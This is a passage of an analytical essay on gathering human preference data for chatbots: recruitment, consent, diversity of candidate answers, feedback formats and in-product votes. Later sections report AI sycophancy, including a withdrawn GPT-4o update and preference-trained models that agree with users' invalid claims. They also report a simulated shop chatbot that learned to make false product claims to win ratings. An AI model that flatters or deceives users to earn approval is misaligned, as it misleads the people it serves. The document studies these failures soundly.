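A later experiment supports this view. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PRISM's ratings to train one model on everyone's preferences together and another that also adapted to each person. Participants then returned to compare these with the original model, without this training, and with models given a written description of the user. They were not told which was which. They chose the first answer from the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the models given descriptions 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the adapted model 1.5 points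 above the pooled one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled one 4.3 points above the original, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general wanted.

Better methods can predict preferences somewhat more accurately from the same number of labels. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each person's labels by predicting their opinion of unlabelled answers. With 25 labels per person from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, the method predicted choices with 83.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a pooled model. For new users with 12 labels each, the figures were 81.0% and 78.1%. Accuracy varied by two to three points between runs, so these gains are small but plausible.

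With 100 labels per person, PerSPL reached 70.7% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 63.2% for the pooled model. Another 50 labels per person raised its accuracy only to 70.9%, so the money for them would have been better spent on more people, at least for this task. The result may not carry over to questions that divide people more. Dong and colleagues found that the five most active annotators in the Reddit data each agreed with the majority between 81% and 87% of the time, which leaves fairly little individual taste to learn.

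### Dropout

Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, 104 completed the survey but no conversations. Losing this many people can't change a result much. If 60% of the remaining participants prefer answer A, then between 56% and 63% of all 1,500 do, whichever answer the 104 prefer.

Follow-up studies usually lose more participants. Kirk and colleagues got 530 of the 1,500 back for PRISM-X two years later, and the same calculation gives a range from 21% to 86%. The ends of that range assume that all the missing people would have answered the same way, which is very unlikely, but the data can't rule it out. People who return after two years may also be unusually interested in AI or loyal to the panel.

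Participants who return may have changed. Among returning participants, the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. A study that recruited people to represent the general public in 2023 therefore recorded many first impressions, which may be a poor guide to what regular users want now.

### Consent and re-identification

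PRISM told participants in its consent form that the researchers would publish their answers under a numerical ID. Participants could stop at any time but received no payment for a stage they left unfinished, so someone who became uncomfortable near the end of the conversations had a financial reason to continue. Participants had 14 days to withdraw their data. The researchers also promised to consider removal requests after publication, but they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

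A combination of ordinary details can identify someone in such data even without their name. An automated check flagged 167 texts by PRISM participants as possibly containing personal information, and a manual review found none. But PRISM recruited only one person in Iceland, where 11 Prolific members met its criteria. A friend might well recognise that person from their age group, religion and six conversations.

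AI models have also made it easier for strangers to recognize participants in this way. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews and reports that 61 led to a named individual. There is no list of correct identities to check those names against, so some may be wrong, which could also harm the people named. Scientists are probably easier to find than most people because they publish their work. PRISM's terms forbid attempts to identify participants but can't prevent them.

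The memory study's data are riskier because they combine a profile, recent events and real questions. Before release, the researchers plan to replace names with consistent placeholders, make dates and places vaguer, and have a person review each participant's complete record. The same rules apply to friends and relatives mentioned in the memories, who never agreed to take part. If removing a detail would change the reason for a choice, the researchers will withhold the comparison. For example, someone might prefer an answer because it accounts for a rare illness, and the label would make no sense without that detail. The most personal questions are therefore the hardest to publish, though first-party labels may matter most for them.

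Participants also care how researchers learn their preferences. In PRISM-X, they gave an average acceptability score of 74.2 out of 100 to methods that ask people directly, such as ratings, and 52.5 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics. The memory study used chat history, but participants ran the extraction themselves and could edit the profile, which may make this method more acceptable.

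### Who is missing from online panels

PRISM included people born in 75 countries, but they lived in only 38. None lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan or Nigeria. All 6,584 eligible Prolific members in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of participants born in the Middle East came from Israel. Kirk and colleagues report that Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, but this result mostly reflects the opinions of English-speaking South Africans who take online studies.

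About 65% of participants were white, 59% had a degree and 7% were 65 or older. Nearly all the text was in English. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone. The memory study was open only to people with a ChatGPT account and enough past conversations to draw on.

Recruiting through other companies can fill some of these gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The project hired them through a data-labelling company and paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. It asked annotators for their personal opinions and told them not to consider what the company might value. Professional annotators may still find it hard to set aside what clients usually want.

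Volunteers are another option. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed training data in 35 languages. About half of the data was in English, 20% in German and 10% in Spanish, so opening the project to everyone didn't produce balanced language coverage.

Researchers could also recruit through organisations such as patient groups, unions or village associations. This could reach people who would never join a panel, and members might trust a familiar organiser more than an unfamiliar website. But members can differ from the rest of their community and may hesitate to disagree with whoever invited them. Community assemblies add group discussion, which Kirk and colleagues note may lead to different results from asking people one at a time. If the aim is to learn what each person wants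 from a chatbot, researchers should collect individual labels before the discussion begins.

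## What responses should people choose between?

Participants can only choose between the answers they are shown. A company can recruit the right people, collect those people's own questions and still fail to learn what they want if none of the answers offers it.

Suppose someone whose father has just died writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and hopes for a reply that draws on their faith. One response says that healing takes time, the other suggests a support group, and they choose the second. The label is first-party and sincere, but it doesn't record their wish for a faith-based reply because neither response offered one.

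More labels of the same kind won't help. Suppose the person's reward for an answer is $wx + s$, where $x$ is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, $w$ is how much they value religious answers, and $s$ covers everything else. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers:

$$r(a) - r(b) = w(x_a - x_b) + (s_a - s_b)$$

If both answers are secular, the first term is zero whatever $w$ is. A thousand such choices tell the developer nothing about $w$.

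Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Wiki surveys* describes a 1979 experiment by Schuman and Presser, who asked people what they would most want in a job. Some chose from a list of five options, and others answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of the open answers were not on the list.

### Five countries and 21 models

Meta researchers looked for the same problem in chatbot answers in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They used the polling company YouGov to survey 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each participant 20 of them, each with four possible answers.

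One answer was the ordinary reply from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers had the same model write further answers reflecting different values, and picked three by hand: one from each end of a value dimension and one in between. About 70% of the sets used one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and individual autonomy.
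- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress tolerance, diversity and a say in decisions.

On the first dimension, a participant scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one. The second dimension used the same scale, with 1 for the self-expression answer. Participants' average scores varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar across the five countries. Recruiting people from many countries therefore wouldn't be enough to capture the differences between participants if the answers offered all leaned toward the same values.

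The answers did lean the same way. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had an automatic judge compare each reply with the balanced answer. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants had scores at or above the models' lowest on both dimensions. (The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.)

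Participants chose Llama's ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. The 41% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked what models normally write. The researchers left choices of the ordinary answer out of the main scores because it usually gave one side two of the four options. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion also removed the answer people chose most often. Including these choices shifted the scores towards self-expression, but the scores stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

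Chance probably also widened the spread. An average American saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions and picked something other than the ordinary answer on five or six of them, which leaves about three choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random three times would have a 37% chance of scoring a third or less, which would make them look like a traditionalist. So the survey is good evidence that many people sometimes choose answers that models rarely write, but much weaker evidence about how many consistently want them.

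### Writing the answers together

Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by running one or more models several times on the same question. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one among four independent answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

With $p$ at 4%, that chance is 15%. Raising it to 60% would take about 23 answers, far more than anyone would read.

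Meta's alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. One model writes all four answers in a single reply, following the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The instruction didn't mention traditional or survival values, but averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

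For example, GPT-4o independently generated four replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and all of them began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested starting with just five minutes of work.

Two simpler fixes work less well. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably produce a wider range of values. Using several models mostly adds variety in wording and layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 recent models and found that they say similar things in different words, differing most in how they open and close their answers and whether they use headings. Participants shown responses from several models may therefore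 choose between layouts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, headings and length were already the strongest predictors of choice.

Qiu and colleagues also found that between 2024 and 2026 individual models became more repetitive but, on most measures, less like one another. Running one model four times therefore gives even less variety than it used to. They didn't measure values, so the 41% figure, which comes from early 2025 models, may have changed since.

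Having a model list several answers in one pass doesn't seem to make them worse. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that answers produced this way were more diverse and of comparable quality. The exact instruction may not matter much either. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for many answers did about as well as a more elaborate technique.

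A model's response can still caricature the values it is supposed to represent. One of Llama's replies about procrastination began "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". When Meta later built its dataset, it told the model to avoid such openings. A religious person might reject a religious answer because it is clumsy, and the label would then suggest that they prefer secular answers.

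### What models learn from varied answers

Meta's researchers next tested whether training can teach a model a preference that is known to exist. Using questions from PRISM, they had a GPT-4o judge play a person who always wants one of the four values. The judge chose answers from three kinds of candidate sets: answers Llama wrote independently, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers Llama wrote as a set. The researchers trained models on these choices and had the same judge compare them with the models before this training.

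The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained version of a small Llama model, where 50% means no improvement. The training method was direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model using pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

| Value the judge wanted | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, answers written together |
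|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Varied answers helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which models' answers already lean towards. If every answer is equally secular, people's choices can't show whether they prefer secular or religious answers.

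Three other methods mostly gave the same result, often with smaller gains. The clearest exception came from putting ten example choices in the small model's prompt instead of training it. For survival values, examples from jointly written answers gave 42.8%, and examples from the 21 models gave 49.4%.

Because the judge's preference was fixed and known, the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses well. But the method had an obvious advantage, because the instruction asked for diverse values and the test measured values. Meta's researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the method works for other kinds of preference, such as how blunt an answer should be.

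### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used joint writing to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons. In each, an annotator picked the best of four answers but did not rank the other three. Annotators started with questions that Meta supplied and then wrote their own. The first set of answers in a conversation had three varied answers and one ordinary Llama reply, and later sets had four varied answers. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people's choices differ.

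Annotators also gave written reasons for 44% of their choices. One preferred an answer about parenting for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". The choice alone wouldn't have shown whether the annotator preferred the answer for that reason or for its length or tone.

A language model wrote the supplied questions, and Meta instructed it to avoid emotional health, physical health and politics, among other subjects. That instruction would probably have excluded the question about grief. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own questions, but the supplied ones may omit many topics on which people's values matter most.

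Answers that vary along one dimension may not vary along another. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset from 2022. The chosen and rejected answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs in Community Alignment and 40% in HH-RLHF. When the two answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other datasets, so the shortage of differing pairs doesn't explain the whole gap between Community Alignment and the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on who the annotators are, which examples they see and what kind of judgment the task asks for, but the three datasets differ in all of these at once.

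### What each answer format records

The options people have for answering matter as well as the replies they compare. The grieving person, shown two secular replies, could tell the developer much more with a "neither" button or a text box than by choosing between A and B.

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Which answer the person prefers | Indifference, strength, and whether either answer is acceptable |
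| A, B or no preference | Indifference as well | Strength, and whether the answers were equally good or equally bad |
| The same, plus "both are bad" | Whether either answer was good enough | What a good answer would have been |
| Strength scale, from "A much better" to "B much better" | How large the difference seems | Whether either answer is acceptable |
| Separate rating for each answer | How good each answer seems on its own | Small differences, and easy comparison between people |
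| Free text | Reasons, and wishes that no option met | Speed, and easy analysis |

Suppose 60 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 30 don't care. If a developer offers a "no preference" button and then discards those votes, A wins 86% of the rest, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.79. If the developer forces a choice and the 30 pick at random, A wins 75%, a gap of 1.10. The reward model therefore learns a different strength of preference from the same people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forced choices distort preference strength in this way. Discarding ties creates a different problem, because ties are most common when the models are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched models in Chatbot Arena, and warns that dropping ties makes differences look easier to detect than they are.

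People also differ in how often they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compared ways of collecting aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared one, while another did 25.7% of the time. Their use of the five-point rating scale varied even more, with the share of scores at either end ranging from 10% to 81%. A rating also depends on what else is on the screen. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings given to answers one at a time with ratings given in pairs, and the two sets implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons.

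The "both are bad" option comes closest to recording that the right answer was missing, but people's standards for choosing it change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among votes by the same person. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Developers can therefore compare people's choices between two answers across months more safely than their judgments of whether an answer is good enough.

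Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer takes little more time than asking which one they prefer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer, which they reported took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. Training on these amounts reduced prediction error by 56% compared with training on plain choices. Money makes the scale concrete, though $5 means more to some people than to others.

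Free text can also supply new options for other people to judge. Salganik describes a survey for the New York City Mayor's Office that asked residents to choose between ideas for a greener city and let them add their own. It began with 25 ideas from the office, and residents added 464, including eight of the ten that scored highest. In a Meta pilot study, participants who liked none of the answers could likewise describe a better one. For a chatbot study, a strength scale with a middle option, a "neither would help" button and an optional text box would capture most of this without making the task much longer.

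### Do varied options exaggerate differences?

Participants in these studies see several answers side by side, while a chatbot user normally sees one. A user might not notice the difference that led a participant to choose one answer over another.

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, tested this with 249 students, who imagined selling a book of their own poems. Those who compared several outcomes predicted a happiness of 3.3 out of 9 if they sold 80 copies and 8.5 if they sold 240. Those who considered only one outcome predicted 7.1 for 80 copies and 7.9 for 240, so comparison made the gap about seven times as large. Hsee and Zhang expected comparison to widen the gap for differences of degree but not for differences in kind, such as selling some copies or none. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated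 two of the original experiments with 824 people and got the same result for the poems but not for the other experiment.

If the theory carries over to chatbots, a slight difference in warmth or length will seem more important when people compare answers than when they use the chatbot. Whether a reply to a grieving person mentions God is closer to a difference in kind, and the person would probably notice it without seeing another reply. Many of the differences between Meta's answers fall between these cases. The researchers also favoured sets whose answers were clearly distinct, which makes preferences easier to detect but may make them look more important than they are.

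People may find very different answers about equally helpful. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay people rated emotional-support replies in which a model acted as a friend, acted as a therapist or responded as usual. The three versions differed substantially in how often they endorsed or reframed what the user said, but their average helpfulness ratings were 2.87, 2.78 and 2.73. Individual raters may still have cared which version they got, because the averages could have been similar even if half the raters wanted a friend and the other half a therapist.

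Varied options are best for finding out which preferences exist. But how often people choose an option doesn't reliably show how often the difference between options would matter to them, especially when the set leaves out the answer they would normally get. Community Alignment includes that answer only at the start of each conversation, so its later comparisons can't show whether people would have preferred it. Developers should include the normal answer in every set. Before changing a chatbot, they should also give some users the new version on its own and ask whether it helped.

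## Can labels be gathered while people use a product?

A chatbot company can also ask people what they prefer while they use its product. The user has a real question, knows why they asked it and will read the answer anyway, so the company gets a first-party label without recruiting or paying anyone. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message and asks which is better. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions and compare the answers from two anonymous models. WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for the conversation logs.

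A company that gathers labels while people use its product gives up most of the control it would have in a study with recruited participants. Users decide what to ask, whether to give a label and how much care to take.

### Votes, reactions and everyday behaviour

Side-by-side votes come closest to the labels that recruited participants give. The user compares two answers to the same question, so the company can use the choice directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. But a vote doesn't show whether the user read both answers or just clicked on one to get back to work.

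A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one answer, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred another. Most answers get no reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers studied the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts were most common in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

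The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive hearts, using messages without hearts as negative examples. A useful answer that someone read without giving it a heart was therefore labelled the same way as a bad one. Users also rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

Edits are more specific, because a user who rewrites part of a drafted email shows what they wanted changed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) cites a 2024 project that learned preferences from such edits, but notes that most methods of this kind suit only a narrow range of tasks. The company also has to see the edit. If a user pastes the draft into another program and rewrites it there, the company can't tell them apart from a satisfied user.

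Follow-up messages are much more common than reactions. Liu and colleagues labelled conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of Chatbot Arena logs. They counted praise as positive feedback and counted rephrased questions, corrections and requests for missing information as negative. By that definition, 165 of 179 follow-up messages in the WildChat conversations contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. The definition is broad, since someone who asks for more detail may have liked the first answer and become curious.

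Companies would need software to find this feedback in millions of conversations. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had marked, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Praise was also sometimes misleading, since some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request.

*WildFeedback* describes a way to turn follow-ups into pairs of preferred and rejected answers automatically, but training on them doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about to address the complaints, then trained two small models on the results. For comparison, they also trained on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen questions. With WildChat data, the rewritten answers led to higher scores on a test of short questions (6.86 compared with 6.19 for one of the models) but lower scores on longer, more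 detailed ones (23.4 compared with 28.7). Complaints often reveal something the original question left out, and a model that learns to guess such unstated wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

Continued use is the easiest signal to collect, but it is also the hardest to interpret because people may leave when the chatbot has failed or when it has solved their problem, and may return out of habit. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in their second week. For example, if 50% of users with the lower share returned, about 52% of those with the higher share would. This link is weak, and it doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people return. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as continued use can be much harder to predict from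 individual answers.

### Estimating how carefully people vote

Researchers often check recruited participants by repeating a question or including one with a known answer. Neither check suits a product in which users choose the questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose getting the two answers from different models, or different versions of one model, where model A is known to be better on average than model B. A careful user should choose A more often, while someone who clicks at random should choose each about half the time. In their formula,

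$$P(\text{user } j \text{ chooses } A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would choose A, and $\eta_j$ is user $j$'s attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 80%, a half-attentive user chooses A 65% of the time, and one who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time.

The company can't observe attentiveness, so it has to estimate each user's attentiveness and the mix of users at the same time. Expectation-maximization does this by alternating between the two. With only two types of user, it works as follows:

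1. Start with a guess, for example that 40% of users are fully attentive and 60% click at random.
2. For each user, calculate the probability that they are attentive. Suppose someone chose A in 35 of 50 votes. An attentive user is $(0.8/0.5)^{35} \times (0.2/0.5)^{15}$, or about 15, times as likely as a random clicker to produce that record. Combined with the starting guess, this gives a 91% chance that the user is attentive.
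3. Average these probabilities to get a new estimate of the share of attentive users. Then re-estimate each type's attentiveness from the votes, counting each user towards a type in proportion to their probability of belonging to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, then keep the votes of users who are probably attentive.

The algorithm uses only how often each person chose A, not the questions or answers, so it needs many votes from each person. In step 2, someone who chose A in 7 of 10 votes would have only a 53% chance of being attentive, despite choosing A at the same rate.

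Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 30 to 50 votes each. A reward model chose the answer when a simulated user was paying attention, and a coin flip chose it otherwise. The researchers kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their votes. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the same model before training.

| Models that wrote the answers | How often an attentive user prefers A | Trained on all users | Trained after filtering | Trained after perfect filtering |
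|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model wrote both answers, careful and careless users had the same voting pattern, so filtering made no difference. In other tests, filtering raised the win rate by one to eight percentage points.

These results show that the method can remove random clicks. The simulation didn't test whether it keeps careful people with unusual tastes, because a single reward model generated every attentive choice. That same reward model also evaluated the trained models.

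The basic method would be harder to apply to real users because it assumes that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate $\mu$ by labelling a few dozen examples, but then the test of whether users are careful would depend partly on a third party's taste. They also point out that an attentive user with a $\mu$ of 60% votes exactly like a user with a $\mu$ of 100% and an attentiveness of 0.2, since both choose A 60% of the time.

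The problem is even bigger for someone who carefully chooses B most of the time, perhaps because A's answers are too long. Attentiveness can't fall below zero in this formula, so the algorithm will treat that person as careless. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ separately for groups of users who ask about similar topics, but that won't help a person whose taste differs from the rest of their group. Telling such people apart from careless ones requires other evidence, such as whether they give the same answer when asked again.

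The method also makes the product slightly worse, because one of the two answers has to come from a weaker model. A company would probably choose two models of fairly similar quality to avoid annoying its users, but it would then need more votes to tell careful users from careless ones.

### A separate ranking for each user

If users vote often enough, a company could in principle find the best model for each of them. *Personalized Benchmarking* tested this with votes on 20 models from a 2023 Chatbot Arena dataset. Only 115 of the dataset's 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes. The researchers compared each of these 115 users' rankings of the models with the overall ranking.

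*Personalized Benchmarking* calculated the rankings with both Elo and Bradley-Terry scores. Elo, a system from chess, starts every model at the same score and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote. The correlation between each user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail to reflect what most users prefer.

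That conclusion is too strong, because small numbers of votes would produce low correlations even if everyone had the same taste. Each vote involves two models, so 25 votes spread over 20 models give each model about 2.5 comparisons. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and each model has $k$ comparisons, the expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones is roughly

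$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 0.25/k}}$$

If $s$ is 15 percentage points, a user whose taste matched the average exactly would have an expected correlation of about 0.43 after 25 votes and about 0.59 after 59 votes, which is close to the average number of votes for these users. The value of $s$ is an assumption, but the calculation shows that chance could explain much of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

Both methods used the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why they disagree so much. Bradley-Terry scores are unstable when there are few votes. A model that has won its only comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always fits the data better. Elo would raise the same model's score by only 16 points if both models started with equal scores. The near-zero correlation may therefore come largely from the method.

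*Personalized Benchmarking* also predicted users' Elo scores from their topics and writing style, with 35% less error than when it predicted the average scores for everyone. For Bradley-Terry scores, the error was 12% lower. But the test included only 18 users, and the researchers chose their prediction model's design based on its results for those same users, so the real improvement is probably smaller. A more convincing test would split each person's votes in half and check whether a ranking from one half predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

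### Who votes, and is it the same person?

People who leave feedback aren't a random sample of users. Companies don't usually set quotas for them, the way researchers do for recruited panels, and a few enthusiastic users can supply much of the data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and note that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may overrepresent those that went badly.

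Why people visit a site also matters. Liu and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's visitors often come to test models, while WildChat's users mostly wanted help with a task. Arena's logs have shorter conversations than WildChat's, with more trick questions and poorly defined tasks. A user who types a riddle to see which model fails is a question owner with a first-party preference, but their vote is weak evidence of what they would want from a chatbot at work.

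Companies can reduce this problem by showing the comparison to a random sample of users and recording how many skip it. They can then check whether people who vote ask about the same subjects as people who don't. Even so, they will get no labels from people who always skip the comparison.

Estimating attentiveness or personal taste also requires knowing which votes came from the same person. A company whose users log in can usually tell, although families share accounts. Public logs are less reliable. WildChat didn't require an account, so researchers link its conversations through hashed IP addresses, which are network addresses converted into codes. Everyone in an office may share one address, and one person may have different addresses at home, at work and on their phone. If a careful and a careless user share an address, the algorithm treats them as one moderately attentive person. If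 both are careful but want different things, a personal ranking will suit neither.

### Votes for agreeable answers

Some votes reward a chatbot for telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, in five AI assistants, and concluded that people's preference for sycophantic answers was part of the cause.

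Agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted their comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Claims in the user's message | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
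| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is worrying for product feedback. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user and Community Alignment's annotators were recruited for a study of values. Someone who has just argued with a friend has a reason to prefer the answer that takes their side, but a paid annotator doesn't. The results for different stakes fit this explanation. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

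Other explanations are possible. Chatbot Arena's two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better written. Also, a language model graded the claims and answers, though it matched human judgments about 92% of the time in two checks.

Training on this kind of feedback was part of the reason OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

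Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage were positive. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users seemed to like it. The test couldn't have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

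OpenAI changed several things in that update, including how the model used memory, so the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings did on their own. Meta's experiment with hearts gives clearer evidence. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight and by 28% with a larger one. The model's tone became more cheerful, and strong training for hearts could lead it to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues say helpfulness and safety were maintained overall, but the models' scores on both fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

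### Pleased now or satisfied later

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that a judgment made at the time of use can mislead when the consequences come later. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city may love an answer that tells them to go, but feel differently about it after six months there.

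*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of satisfaction in a simulated shop. A chatbot had information about the features of three products, and a customer had to ask it about them before choosing one or none. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid.

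At first, language models played the customers. As the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers instead rated the chatbot after learning what they had bought, it could no longer earn a good rating by raising false hopes, and both satisfaction and utility rose.

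Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots with people, who gave one rating after the conversation and another after seeing the outcome. Satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings dropped once people saw the outcome. People were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on later ratings and got higher utility from it. The shop was artificial, and its outcomes were quick and easy to check, unlike most outcomes of advice about a job or a relationship.

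Sharma and colleagues looked for similar effects in real conversations with Claude, searching for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

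Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, usually to a partner or someone they were dating, then came back to say they regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". These conversations received fewer thumbs-up than average, so ratings can reflect regret if the user has already seen the result. But most people never return to the same conversation to report how things went.

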